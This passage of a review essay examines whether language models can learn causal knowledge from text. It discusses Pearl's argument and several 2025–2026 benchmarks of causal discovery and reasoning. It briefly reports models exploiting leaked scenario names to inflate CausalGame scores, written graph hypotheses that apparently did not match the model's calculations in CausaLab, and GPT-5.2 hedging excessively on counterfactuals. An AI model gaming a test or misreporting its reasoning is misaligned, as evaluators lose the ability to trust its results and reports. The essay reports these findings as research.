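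Simpler rules can also earn some reward in this task, such as repeating whichever action gave the highest value of E during the experiments. Lampinen and colleagues found that the agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than did two rules of this kind and two based on correlations. They also tried a version with ten variables, in which a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to test only those five, even in combinations that the expert had never tested in the training data.

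A more elaborate game used objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these features, but it was not told which feature counted. To find out, it could use a magic wand to change one object. If the agent made an object a different colour from the others, picked it up and received no reward, then colour was not the feature. Agents learned this game better when they also had to predict short written explanations, such as that an object had earned a reward because its shape was unique.

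Explanations could even make up for information missing from the rest of the data. In one experiment, the rewarded object in the training episodes was unique in all three features, so the actions and rewards did not reveal which feature mattered. In later tests, a different object was unique in each feature. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the uniquely shaped object, while those that had learned from explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations might provide the reference to the world outside the data that Pearl had said was missing. But the agents followed whichever explanation they received, and nothing else in their data would have shown that an explanation was false.

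Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three features mattered, and the test game depended on the third. Chinchilla could find the new feature when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not when they contained neither. This result is now mainly of historical interest. The model dates from 2022, and the researchers used only three prompts in each condition, choosing examples that had worked well on the two familiar features.

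Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the experiments. The causal graphs were small and had no loops, the expert was close to perfect, and there were few possible experiments to choose from. The agents also had to intervene at test time, and a follow-up experiment confirmed that watching the variables was not enough. The agents had learned from passive data how to get the missing causal information, but they got it by acting, so the results are compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem.

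### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Imitation can go wrong when the expert knows something that the records omit. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A learner that sees only which box the expert opened and what was inside will conclude that an opened box always contains the prize, which is correct as a prediction about the expert.

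Now suppose the learner has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks each box half the time. If it then uses the statistics it learned from the expert, it will be certain that the box it picked contains the prize. It has treated its own random choice as evidence, as though someone who knew the answer had made it. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, where a is the chosen box and θ is the box that holds the prize:

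P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = ½

Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion, and it can also arise when a language model continues its own text. People who write that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers have usually seen the menu. A model that produces the same sentence may have had no information about the menu, but it will then predict the rest of the conversation as though the sentence came from someone who had seen it.

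A learner can avoid the mistake by treating its own actions as interventions, but Ortega and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the causal structure. If opening a box somehow determined where the prize was, choosing a box really would settle its location. The learner can also avoid the mistake if it can see whatever the expert knew.

This helps to explain why Lampinen and colleagues' agents succeeded. The expert they learned from chose its actions using experimental results that the agents could also see, so it had no hidden knowledge. People who write on the internet often rely on things they have seen but don't mention, which makes web text a less reliable guide to action. Lampinen and colleagues accept that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and expect models to develop more robust causal strategies if they also learn from their own actions, as in reinforcement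 learning.

### Reciting causal facts

Another objection is that language models only repeat what people have written about causes. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of altitude and temperature. A researcher could measure both in many places and, with suitable assumptions, infer that altitude affects temperature. A language model can instead learn this from an encyclopedia. In text, the question of whether altitude affects temperature tends to appear with the answer "yes", and a model can learn this correlation like any other.

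Zečević and colleagues describe such text with a "meta" structural causal model, in which the variables are statements about causes. They see this as a possible loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, because the data contain the causal assumptions a learner needs. If models answer causal questions this way, they will repeat both the correct claims and the mistakes in their sources.

The paper's title also says that language models "are not causal", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definitions. Zečević and colleagues count a model as causal with respect to a question if it correctly answers that question about an intervention, wherever the answer came from. By that standard, a model that only repeats accurate sources is causal about everything those sources cover. They object that reading a fact is not the same as understanding it, and they associate understanding with learning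 from measurements. But most people who know that smoking causes cancer also learned it from someone else. In an earlier paper, *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022), Willig, Zečević and colleagues described the difference between knowing and understanding causes as an unresolved question about people as well as machines.

That paper includes early tests of recitation. GPT-3 answered 11 of 15 abstract questions correctly, including whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, but it began to fail when the chain had six variables. It also answered that a kilogram of metal weighs more than a kilogram of feathers, then gave the right answer when the question included a hint that most people get it wrong.

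Renaming the variables is a more direct test, because a model that depends on remembered facts should do worse when a question's subject is hidden. *Caliper* (2026) applied this test to five open models with up to 14 billion parameters, using CLadder, a collection of causal questions. When anonymous labels replaced the everyday names, average accuracy on questions about interventions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, but accuracy on questions about association did not fall. The models seemed to use what they remembered. However, guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, and results from models this weak are little evidence about much larger ones.

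Recitation cannot explain the five-variable experiment, because the agents used a link from D to E that never appeared in their training data. But those agents were small networks trained on thousands of clean demonstrations, and a model trained on web text might not learn the same skill. Chinchilla's success is weaker evidence against recitation, because its training text may have included similar puzzles.

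### Pearl's concession

Pearl has accepted part of the reply. *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023) is an interview with him about ChatGPT and GPT-4 for the magazine of the American Statistical Association. Pearl said he "had to reconsider" his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions, because he had not considered that the training text might contain causal information. He said the restrictions between the levels of his hierarchy "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He compared this to learning from teachers who had learned from books, and said that "you can learn a lot of causal information from books".

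Pearl had tested ChatGPT by asking whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen on their captain's signal would have lived if one rifleman had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT explained that the other rifleman's shot would still have killed him. Pearl gave the answer an A+ but maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He expected that a user would have to start from scratch with a problem about inoculation that had the same causal structure. He thought people differ from ChatGPT because they are born with a causal template that they update with new information.

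According to summaries of his January 2026 podcast interview, Pearl now says that language models summarise world models that people have already worked out. This is compatible with his 2023 remarks, since a summary of causal knowledge is still causal knowledge. His remaining objection, that models cannot go beyond their sources, is narrower than the one he made in 2018.

The philosophers Wu and Yu (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, go further and argue that GPT-4 refuted Pearl's critique of AI. They say he overlooked the difference between causal reasoning from data and causal reasoning from knowledge, and that a model can get this knowledge from text. They cite tests in which language models scored 97% on identifying which of two things causes the other, 92% on counterfactuals, and 86% on identifying necessary and sufficient causes. They also note that Pearl's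 method usually depends on experts to draw the causal graph. A model that has learned from the experts' writing could suggest a graph.

Wu and Yu distinguish displaying a causal ability from having one, and do not conclude that GPT-4 understands causes. They leave open the possibility that causal inference is itself just a very abstract kind of pattern recognition. Recitation would also produce high scores on familiar causes and effects. The word "refuted" fits Pearl's claim that such systems could not answer questions above the level of association, but not the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns learners without causal assumptions.

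### Whether prediction produces a causal model

If training on text gave a model an internal account of how things work, the model might be able to apply it to cases that nobody had described. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) argues that training gives a model such an account in much the same way as an experiment would. The model learns across many contexts which words make a difference to what follows, just as an experimenter learns which circumstances matter by varying one at a time.

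The comparison has a weakness, because a word can affect a prediction without referring to a cause. In weather reports, "the barometer is falling" makes "storm" more likely, but barometers do not cause storms. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) distinguish the causal mechanisms inside a model, which determine how its inputs affect its outputs, from the causal processes that produced the text, which the model may or may not represent.

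Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 tiny transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols in shuffled order. One symbol represented a common cause and the other two its effects. If each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, seeing one effect should make an observer 80% sure of the cause. Seeing the second should raise this to 94% if it agrees with the first, or lower it to 50% if it doesn't. For one set of symbols, the researchers never trained the models to infer the cause from both effects. The models still came reasonably close to the right probabilities, apparently by reusing what they had learned from other sets. When the researchers altered the part of the network that seemed to hold the estimate of the cause, the model's predictions changed as Bayes' rule would require.

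This is good evidence that next-token prediction can produce an internal estimate of a hidden variable, which the model can then use in new cases, but not that the model learned the direction of causation. The same statistics would arise if one "effect" caused the "common cause", which then caused the other "effect", because this chain is Markov equivalent to the original fork. Mohammadpour and Franke themselves stress the general theoretical limits to recovering causes from data.

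*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports that transformers could also use examples in their prompts to work out counterfactuals in simple settings, and that success depended on diverse training data and on the depth and design of the network.

A less encouraging result comes from planetary motion. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits. It predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly. To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its answers. Predicting the force should have been easy if the model already represented masses and distances.

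In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The formulas that matched the transformer's answers were nonsensical and differed across five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on only one mass and not on distance. The same search found the correct law for a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

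They found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal moves. But when the networks learned new tasks, they tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. Earlier researchers had found a representation of the board inside such a network. The two findings are compatible, because a network can contain information that it does not rely on when learning a new task.

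Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to the design of the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training, the network treated neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it could not calculate distances. Enlarging the network's representation of each token did not help, and the benefit of more data faded.

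Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not build up. With a long record of past positions, it learned to fit an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Johannes Kepler had done. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal quantities that corresponded to Newtonian forces. The orbits were the same in both cases, so the designers determined which account the transformer learned by choosing how many past positions it received. Restricting it to recent positions would suit many physical systems, but the designers already knew that the next position depends only on the last two.

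Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, argues more generally that transformers trained by ordinary next-token prediction do not learn to rely only on the causally relevant tokens before the one they are predicting, no matter how much data or how many parameters they have. The different training method he proposes worked in an artificial world and in a small test with questions in ordinary language. The accompanying proof uses a preference for simple explanations, an assumption from outside the data that the causal hierarchy theorem allows.

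These experiments used small models and artificial data, so they do not establish what a frontier language model has learned. They do show that a network that predicts accurately may have learned either a reusable model of hidden causes or a set of rules of thumb, and that the network's design and the variety of its data affect which it learns.

### Mechanisms nobody has recorded

Written records can support causal conclusions that no author has drawn. Suppose one paper reports that a drug lowers the level of an enzyme, and another reports that lowering the enzyme slows a disease. A model could infer from the two that the drug should slow the disease. The inference might fail if the drug also had a harmful effect by another route, but a human scientist would face the same risk. A passive learner can therefore acquire known facts from written records, along with methods for combining those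 facts and for designing experiments.

This reply does not cover mechanisms that nobody has tested. If people have only ever observed X and Y together, and no other evidence bears on the link between them, more papers about the correlation will not change how likely each of the three explanations is. A model could recommend an experiment that sets X to 1 twenty times, but a person or a machine would still have to run it.

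## How current models do on tests of causal discovery

If a model can only repeat what people have written about causes, it should fail on a system that nobody has written about. Researchers can create any number of such systems with a program that draws a causal graph at random and turns it into equations. The program hides both from the model, which has to work out the graph from measurements or from its own experiments.

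Two tests from 2023 pose causal questions in words. Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell what follows from stated correlations. CLadder contains about 10,000 questions that a program generated from causal graphs, covering all three of Pearl's levels. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, describes performance on Corr2Cause as low and suggests that the task is ill-posed for language models, because correlations alone often don't determine the direction of causation. But a model can still answer correctly in those cases by saying that the claim does not follow.

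The newer results on these two tests are weak evidence about large models. The *Caliper* results come from small models that barely beat guessing, and Roy and Parbhoo's come from a test on which the answer is always "no". Both tests also supply all the premises, so the model never has to decide what to measure.

### An episode in CausaLab

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a simulated laboratory of crystals. Each crystal has a resonance frequency and a few other properties, such as temperature and conductivity, and the same hidden equations govern every crystal. A model receives records of earlier measurements and experiments on one crystal. It must then work out the resonance frequency of another crystal, given that crystal's other properties.

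An invented example with three variables shows what this involves. Suppose the hidden equations are

conductivity := base + 2 × temperature

frequency := 20 + 3 × temperature + conductivity

The base is a starting value that can differ between crystals. The model has records of two crystals, both with a base of 10. One has a temperature of 10, a conductivity of 30 and a frequency of 80. The other has a temperature of 20, a conductivity of 50 and a frequency of 130. At least three formulas for frequency fit both records exactly: 30 + 5 × temperature, 5 + 2.5 × conductivity, and the true one. For a new crystal with a temperature of 10 and a conductivity of 50, the formulas predict 80, 130 and 100 respectively.

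Experiments can distinguish the three formulas. The model takes a crystal with a temperature of 10 and a conductivity of 30, and raises its conductivity base by 20. Conductivity and frequency both rise by 20, to 50 and 100, while temperature stays at 10. Conductivity therefore affects frequency, unit for unit, but not temperature. Next, the model raises the temperature to 20. Conductivity rises by 20 and frequency by 50. Conductivity accounts for 20 of that 50, so temperature must contribute the other 30 directly. These results establish all three arrows in the graph, and the model correctly predicts 100 for the new crystal.

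Changing the base shifts a variable but leaves its causes connected to it, whereas Pearl's do(X=x) would cut them off. At each step, the model also writes down its current graph and its equation for frequency, and a program compares them with the hidden ones. The real systems have three to seven variables. In the standard version, the model is told that all the relationships are linear, that the graph has no loops, and that frequency depends on the other properties.

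### Predicting without the full graph

Yang and colleagues score each graph by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's arrows that are correct, and recall is the share of the true arrows that the model drew:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a graph has nine arrows and a model draws only three, all of them correct, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.33 and its F1 is 0.5. A model that draws the whole graph correctly has an F1 of 1.

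The table gives results for GPT-5.2-high, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, on systems with six variables. The scores are averages, so the F1 scores cannot be calculated exactly from the two columns before them.

| Evidence available to the model | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 observations | 90% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 20 observations | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
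| Up to 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 5 observations, up to 5 interventions | 74% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 5 observations, up to 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can predict well without understanding the mechanism. With 20 observations and no interventions, GPT-5.2-high gave the right frequency in 92% of runs, but its graphs had an F1 of only 0.47. When it could also intervene, it gave the right frequency in 80% of runs and drew much better graphs. The drop in prediction could be partly chance, since it amounts to about six systems out of 50, with one run on each, but the improvement in the graphs is much too large to be explained by chance.

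The F1 is low because the model left arrows out rather than drawing wrong ones. With 20 observations, it identified every direct influence on frequency and drew almost nothing else. Those influences were all it needed, because the new crystal's other properties were visible and only the equation for frequency mattered. Leaving out an arrow is also reasonable when the records do not determine its direction, although a better analyst might have recovered some of the missing arrows.

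These results fit Pearl's argument well. Recall stayed at 0.32 with four times as many observations but more than doubled with a few interventions. The model could direct the arrows into frequency from observations alone because its instructions included a causal assumption that did not come from the data, namely that frequency was an effect.

The results for interventions alone are harder to interpret. On systems with four variables, GPT-5.2-high predicted the frequency correctly in every run when it had up to three interventions and no observations, yet most of the arrows it drew into frequency were wrong. A model that used the wrong inputs should have predicted worse, so its written hypotheses may not have matched its calculations. If so, the graph scores partly measure how well a model reports its reasoning.

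### Stopping before checking

Yang and colleagues examined why a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, failed. It left about half of its interventions unused in both successful and failed runs. In failed runs, its final hypothesis often contradicted measurements it had already made. Adding one step in which the model checked its hypothesis against its data raised correct predictions on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%, or by about six systems in 50. Extra interventions helped only a little, so the main fault was that GPT-5-mini settled on an answer without testing it.

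In another experiment, GPT-5-mini received records of well-chosen interventions instead of choosing its own. Its predictions on four-variable systems improved from 48% to 90% correct, although the F1 of its graphs fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.73. This supports part of the reply that written records contain experiments, because it suggests that a model can learn more from reading about good experiments than from running poor ones, at least for prediction.

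GPT-5.2-high did better than GPT-5-mini on systems of every size. Both started with two observations and could intervene up to four times for each property other than frequency. With three variables, GPT-5.2-high was right every time and GPT-5-mini was right 90% of the time. With seven, they were right 64% and 16% of the time. GPT-5.2-high also produced more accurate graphs of the seven-variable systems, with an F1 of 0.75 against 0.52. The comparison favours larger models, but it does not isolate the effect of size, because the two models also differed in how much reasoning they did.

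These systems are much simpler than most that scientists study. The equations in the standard version contain no noise, and nothing hidden affects the crystals. When Yang and colleagues replaced the linear equations with quadratic ones, GPT-5-mini's correct predictions on four-variable systems fell by half, to 24%. When they instead added a hidden disturbance that could affect frequency itself, the figure fell to between 26% and 40%.

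### Hidden causes and biased samples

In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the main difficulty is hidden causes and biased samples. Its 14 scenarios are games in which a model designs drones by choosing how strongly to protect each of seven components. The model can study records of past missions, but only for the drones that survived. It can then send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, changing the design between batches. It then submits one design, and the simulator sends 1,000 drones of that design on a mission.

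In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Bad weather destroys some antennas, and the drones that lose theirs are more likely to survive, so most of the survivors in the records have damaged antennas. A designer who sees this damage as a weakness will strengthen the antenna and lose more drones. In the other family, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both how high drones fly and how likely they are to fail, so altitude correlates with survival even where it doesn't cause the failures.

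Chen and colleagues tested 30 models, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average survival rate of 68.0%. The best possible designs would achieve 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Submitting the starting design unchanged gave 49.0%, and choosing the protection values at random gave 52.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore closed a little more than half of the gap between the starting design and an optimum of about 82%.

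The optimum is a demanding standard because Chen and colleagues calculated it from equations the models could not see. A model with 200 drones has to rely on small samples. If it sends out ten batches of 20, a design with a true survival rate of 70% will often score anywhere between 60% and 80% in a single batch. Even an ideal experimenter might miss the best design, so part of the shortfall may be unrelated to causal reasoning.

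The models' explanations were weaker than their designs. Each model wrote a short report explaining its design choice, and three other language models graded the reports, giving credit for causal reasoning in only 5 to 7% of sessions. The graders agreed only moderately on the causal reasoning criteria, and a short report may omit something the model had worked out. But the designs also suggest poor understanding. In 9.7% of 504 sessions with the antenna scenarios, the model found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a design with a stronger one. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival with an antenna protection of 5, then went back to 10 for its final design.

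When models did understand the cause, it seemed to help. Chen and colleagues compared sessions in which 75% to 85% of drones had survived the trials. Where the model had also earned credit on all three causal criteria, survival rose by an average of 3.0 points in the final mission. In the other sessions it fell by 4.5 points, as one would expect if the model had picked a design that had done well by chance in a small batch.

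More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its standard reasoning setting, 67.8% at a high setting and 65.4% at the highest, and these differences are smaller than the variation between scenarios. Better software around the models helped more. When Chen and colleagues ran five models in OpenCode, a framework for coding agents, survival rose by an average of 6.9 points but stayed well below the optimum. Average survival also rose, from 63.8% to 72.5%, when the data covered a balanced sample of past missions instead of only the survivors.

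Scores in the game correlated only weakly with most established benchmarks, including tests of coding and general reasoning. If this holds more widely, forecasters who extrapolate general test scores could overestimate progress in causal discovery. However, nearly all the models were recent and strong. Correlations tend to look weaker when a sample leaves out weak performers, so a comparison that included much smaller models might show a closer relationship.

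Some models also bypassed the experiment because the simulator's interface exposed the names of the hidden scenarios. One model inferred from a name that conditions would change between the trials and the final mission. Models that repeated the name in their reports had survival rates that were, on average, 18.5 points higher than after Chen and colleagues fixed the leak. GLM-5.1's rate was 94% with the leak and 66% without it. The 94% rate is difficult to reconcile with a calculated optimum of at most 85%. The main results come from the corrected version.

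### A classical algorithm for comparison

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compares models with an established method of causal discovery given the same evidence, which neither CausaLab nor CausalGame does. It uses random systems of four to seven variables with no hidden common causes. A model receives 15 to 50 rows of measurements. It can then set one variable at a time to a chosen value, within a limited budget, before it submits a graph. These interventions do cut the variable off from its causes.

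The comparison method begins with the PC algorithm, a standard program for causal discovery. The program starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes the link between two variables if they are independent once some of the others are known, then uses colliders to direct as many of the remaining links as it can. Markov equivalence usually leaves some links without a direction. To direct these, Deb and colleagues added a simple rule that sets the variable with the most undirected links to three units above its average and checks which of its neighbours shift.

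| Method | F1 for directed arrows, observing only | F1 for directed arrows, with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm, plus the simple rule when it can intervene | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graphs, drawn without any data | 23.6% | 23.6% |

The algorithm gained 29 points from intervening, while the language models gained almost nothing or did slightly worse. The algorithm's observational score is low because it leaves a link undirected when the evidence is insufficient, and this measure gives no credit for undirected links. When the algorithm could intervene, 66.9% of the arrows it directed were correct, compared with 35.0% for Sonnet, although the two found similar shares of the true arrows. Sonnet beat the algorithm on the two levels with the fewest measurements, where statistical tests of independence are least reliable.

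Sonnet's observational score may be partly due to how Deb and colleagues built the systems. Within each level, every variable receives random noise of the same size, so effects tend to vary more than their causes. A solver could often guess an arrow's direction by checking which variable varies more. This clue is rarely available in real measurements, because their spread depends on the units chosen.

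GPT-5.4 did no better than random guessing, but random guessing scored unusually well on this test. In a typical five-variable system, six of the ten possible pairs are linked, so arrows drawn at random are often right. On sparser graphs, the score for guessing fell from 23.6% to 16.9%. Deb and colleagues call their results "a benchmark audit and calibration report". They used only eight systems at each of six levels, and two language models with one prompt design for each. This is enough to show the algorithm's lead but not to rank models precisely.

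The models also could not write code to analyse all the data at once. In one version they could request correlations and tests of independence, but they then intervened less and did no better. Outside the test, a model that can run code might use the PC algorithm. The result is therefore stronger evidence about what the models can work out from a table of numbers than about what a research system built around them could discover.

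### The effect of model size

Testing whether scale itself helps requires comparing models that differ mainly in size. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Qwen3 family of open models, on a test of how well models reason about causes described in a text. Each of the 4,145 passages comes with three multiple-choice questions. In one example, a patient has a blocked artery in the heart, and a model might have to say what caused the lack of blood flow, what would follow if doctors reopened the artery, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage.

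The first kind of question, which Li and colleagues call causal discovery, only requires the model to find a cause that the passage already gives. To discourage answers from memory, they kept only pairs of events that three strong models had judged causally unrelated without seeing the passages. The table shows accuracy without worked examples in the prompt. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%.

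| Who answered | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 64.5% | 31.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 86.3% | 64.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 88.0% | 67.5% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

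Size helped most with the harder questions. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, accuracy rose by 40 points on questions about interventions and 35 on questions about counterfactuals, while accuracy at finding the cause stopped improving at 4 billion parameters. This is the clearest evidence in these tests that larger models reason better about causes. But the models were working from a causal account they had just read, so the result does not show that larger models are better at finding causes in data.

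People still outscored Gemini 3 Pro by 11 points on questions about interventions and 18 on questions about counterfactuals. Giving the model a few worked examples narrowed the gaps to 8 and 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the correct answers to these questions, and human annotators checked and edited them. Some of the remaining gap could therefore reflect differing judgments about which hypothetical outcome a passage supports.

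Newer models do not always do better. Chang tested models on 454 short causal stories and found that GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 20% of invalid counterfactual claims, while the older GPT-4-Turbo rejected 75%. In 92% of the counterfactual cases, GPT-5.2 answered that the matter depended on missing information, rather than accepting or rejecting the claim. Chang then had a second model, which was not shown the correct answers, check whether each answer followed from the reasoning GPT-5.2 had given for it. With this check, GPT-5.2 hedged less and its results improved, so some of its errors seem to have come from caution rather than a lack of causal knowledge. The same procedure did not help GPT-3.5, which could not produce a coherent argument to check.

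### Open-ended counterfactuals

The writers of multiple-choice tests decide in advance which consequences matter, but historians and policymakers usually have to work that out themselves. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. These questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers score the explanation.

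GPT-5.4 scores each answer in two parts. It breaks the answer into a chain of claims and checks whether the text supports each causal step. It also grades the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as staying within the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two parts. GPT-5.5 came first of six models with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1.

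The most common fault was a gap in the causal chain, where an answer didn't explain how the premise would lead to the consequence it described. Among answers that scored below 60, 49% of GPT-5.5's and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's had this fault. Some answers also relied on real-world assumptions that the premise had removed. In the smartphone example, an answer might discuss social habits that depend on having a smartphone.

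The check on causal steps tests whether an answer states and supports them, so a well-argued falsehood could pass, and a score of 64.6 does not mean that 64.6% of the answer was true. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the automatic scores and human grades, against 0.94 between two human graders. That supports using the automatic grader, but the main comparison includes no answers written by people, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. An expert historian might also lose points for leaving out steps that seem too obvious to mention. GPT-5.4 and the top-ranked model come from the same developer, so the grading may favor that model's style of explanation.

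### Missing information or poor experimental method

The causal hierarchy theorem can't explain most of these failures. It limits what a learner can infer without interventions or causal assumptions, and all three tests on hidden systems let models intervene. In the benchmark by Deb and colleagues, a short fixed procedure learned much more than the language models from the same kind of evidence. The models were weak at choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

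Some of that weakness is probably easy to reduce. GPT-5-mini improved when it had to compare its hypothesis with its own data, and several models designed better drones inside a different software framework. Neither change gave a model new causal knowledge. If the weakness came from a permanent limit on what text-trained systems can discover, it should not shrink so easily. But more reasoning time helped little in the drone game, so it may not be enough to produce better habits.

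Human scores matter for the argument about general intelligence, but among these tests only METER reports them, and it does not involve experiments. Many people might strengthen the antenna too. Chen and colleagues modelled their scenarios on biases that have misled professional researchers, including false correlations that arise because hospital patients are not a random sample of the population. If ordinary adults also reached about 68% survival, the result would show that models fall short of ideal reasoning, but not that they fall short of human intelligence.

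A chemist who studies a real crystal already knows a good deal about heat and electricity, and can rule out many causal graphs before doing any experiments. Such knowledge is useless in artificial systems built from random equations, which makes them a good test of whether a model is reciting what it has read. For the same reason, results on these systems may underestimate how well a model would do on a real problem close to something it has read about. In other ways the systems are easier than real research, because they are small and their measurements are clean.

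None of these scores comes from the strongest models of September 2026. The newest systems tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and CausaLab's main results are for GPT-5.2. The scores are better evidence of particular weaknesses than of what the best current systems can do.

Developers could also train models on tasks like these. The tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can generate unlimited new hidden systems and score every submitted graph exactly. Deb and colleagues list training in experimental design among the possible uses of their benchmark. A model trained this way would learn from the results of its own interventions, so it would no longer be the passive learner that Pearl and Mitchell had in mind.

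## Whether systems trained by acting escape the argument

Pearl and Mitchell describe a learner that only receives data. This is true of pretraining, but developers now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the data come from the model's own attempts. Many of these systems also act while people use them, by running programs or operating a computer. How far this answers their objection depends on what a system can change and what it can learn from the result.

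### Where current systems act

Reinforcement learning began as a small addition to pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor) of reinforcement learning for an early reasoning model, R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord doubted that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached that point, but thought they were probably close.

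In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program checks them. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt scores 0.75 above average and each failing attempt scores 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, roughly in proportion to these differences.

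| Activity | What the system changes | What the result can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a mathematics problem | The answer it submits | Whether the checker accepts that answer |
| Fixing a program | Lines of code | What those lines do |
| Using a website or desktop | The state of the software | How the software responds |
| Running a laboratory experiment | A physical system | How that part of the world works |

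In all four activities, the system's choices produce the data. But a model that solves mathematics problems affects only whether the checker accepts its answers, so it learns very little about causes, no matter how long it trains.

A deployed model usually has fixed parameters, so whatever it discovers is stored only in its notes or in the text of the session. But it can still experiment by, for example, editing a program and reading the output. This gives it new causal information about that program, even if the information is later lost.

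### Changing a line and running it again

In an invented example, a shop's program adds up the day's orders every night. Over 50 nights, it logged 12 warnings that its cache (quick-access memory) was full and 10 wrong totals, each with a warning. Someone who read only the log couldn't tell whether a full cache corrupted the totals or busy days caused both problems separately.

An agent takes the file from one bad night, which lists 1,040 orders of €10 each and so should total €10,400. It runs the program on the file four times.

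| Run | Orders the cache can hold | Most orders the program will read | Warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1,000 | Yes | €10,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | No | €10,000 |
| 3 | 900 | 2,000 | Yes | €10,400 |
| 4 | 900 | 1,000 | Yes | €10,000 |

Enlarging the cache stops the warning but leaves the total wrong, so the full cache did not cause the error. Raising the reading limit corrects the total, even though the warning has returned. When the agent restores the old limit, the total is wrong again, so it is unlikely that some other change had corrected it.

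Each edit replaces one of the program's rules and leaves the others unchanged, which is how Pearl defines an intervention. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the same correspondence in reverse, representing structural causal models as Python programs so that a computer can answer causal questions about them by running the code.

The third run also shows whether that night's total would have been right with a higher limit, which is a counterfactual question. This is possible because a program can run again on the same file, whereas Pearl's headache patient can't relive the same day. The comparison works only if nothing else differs between the runs, so it may be misleading if the program depends on the time or a network connection.

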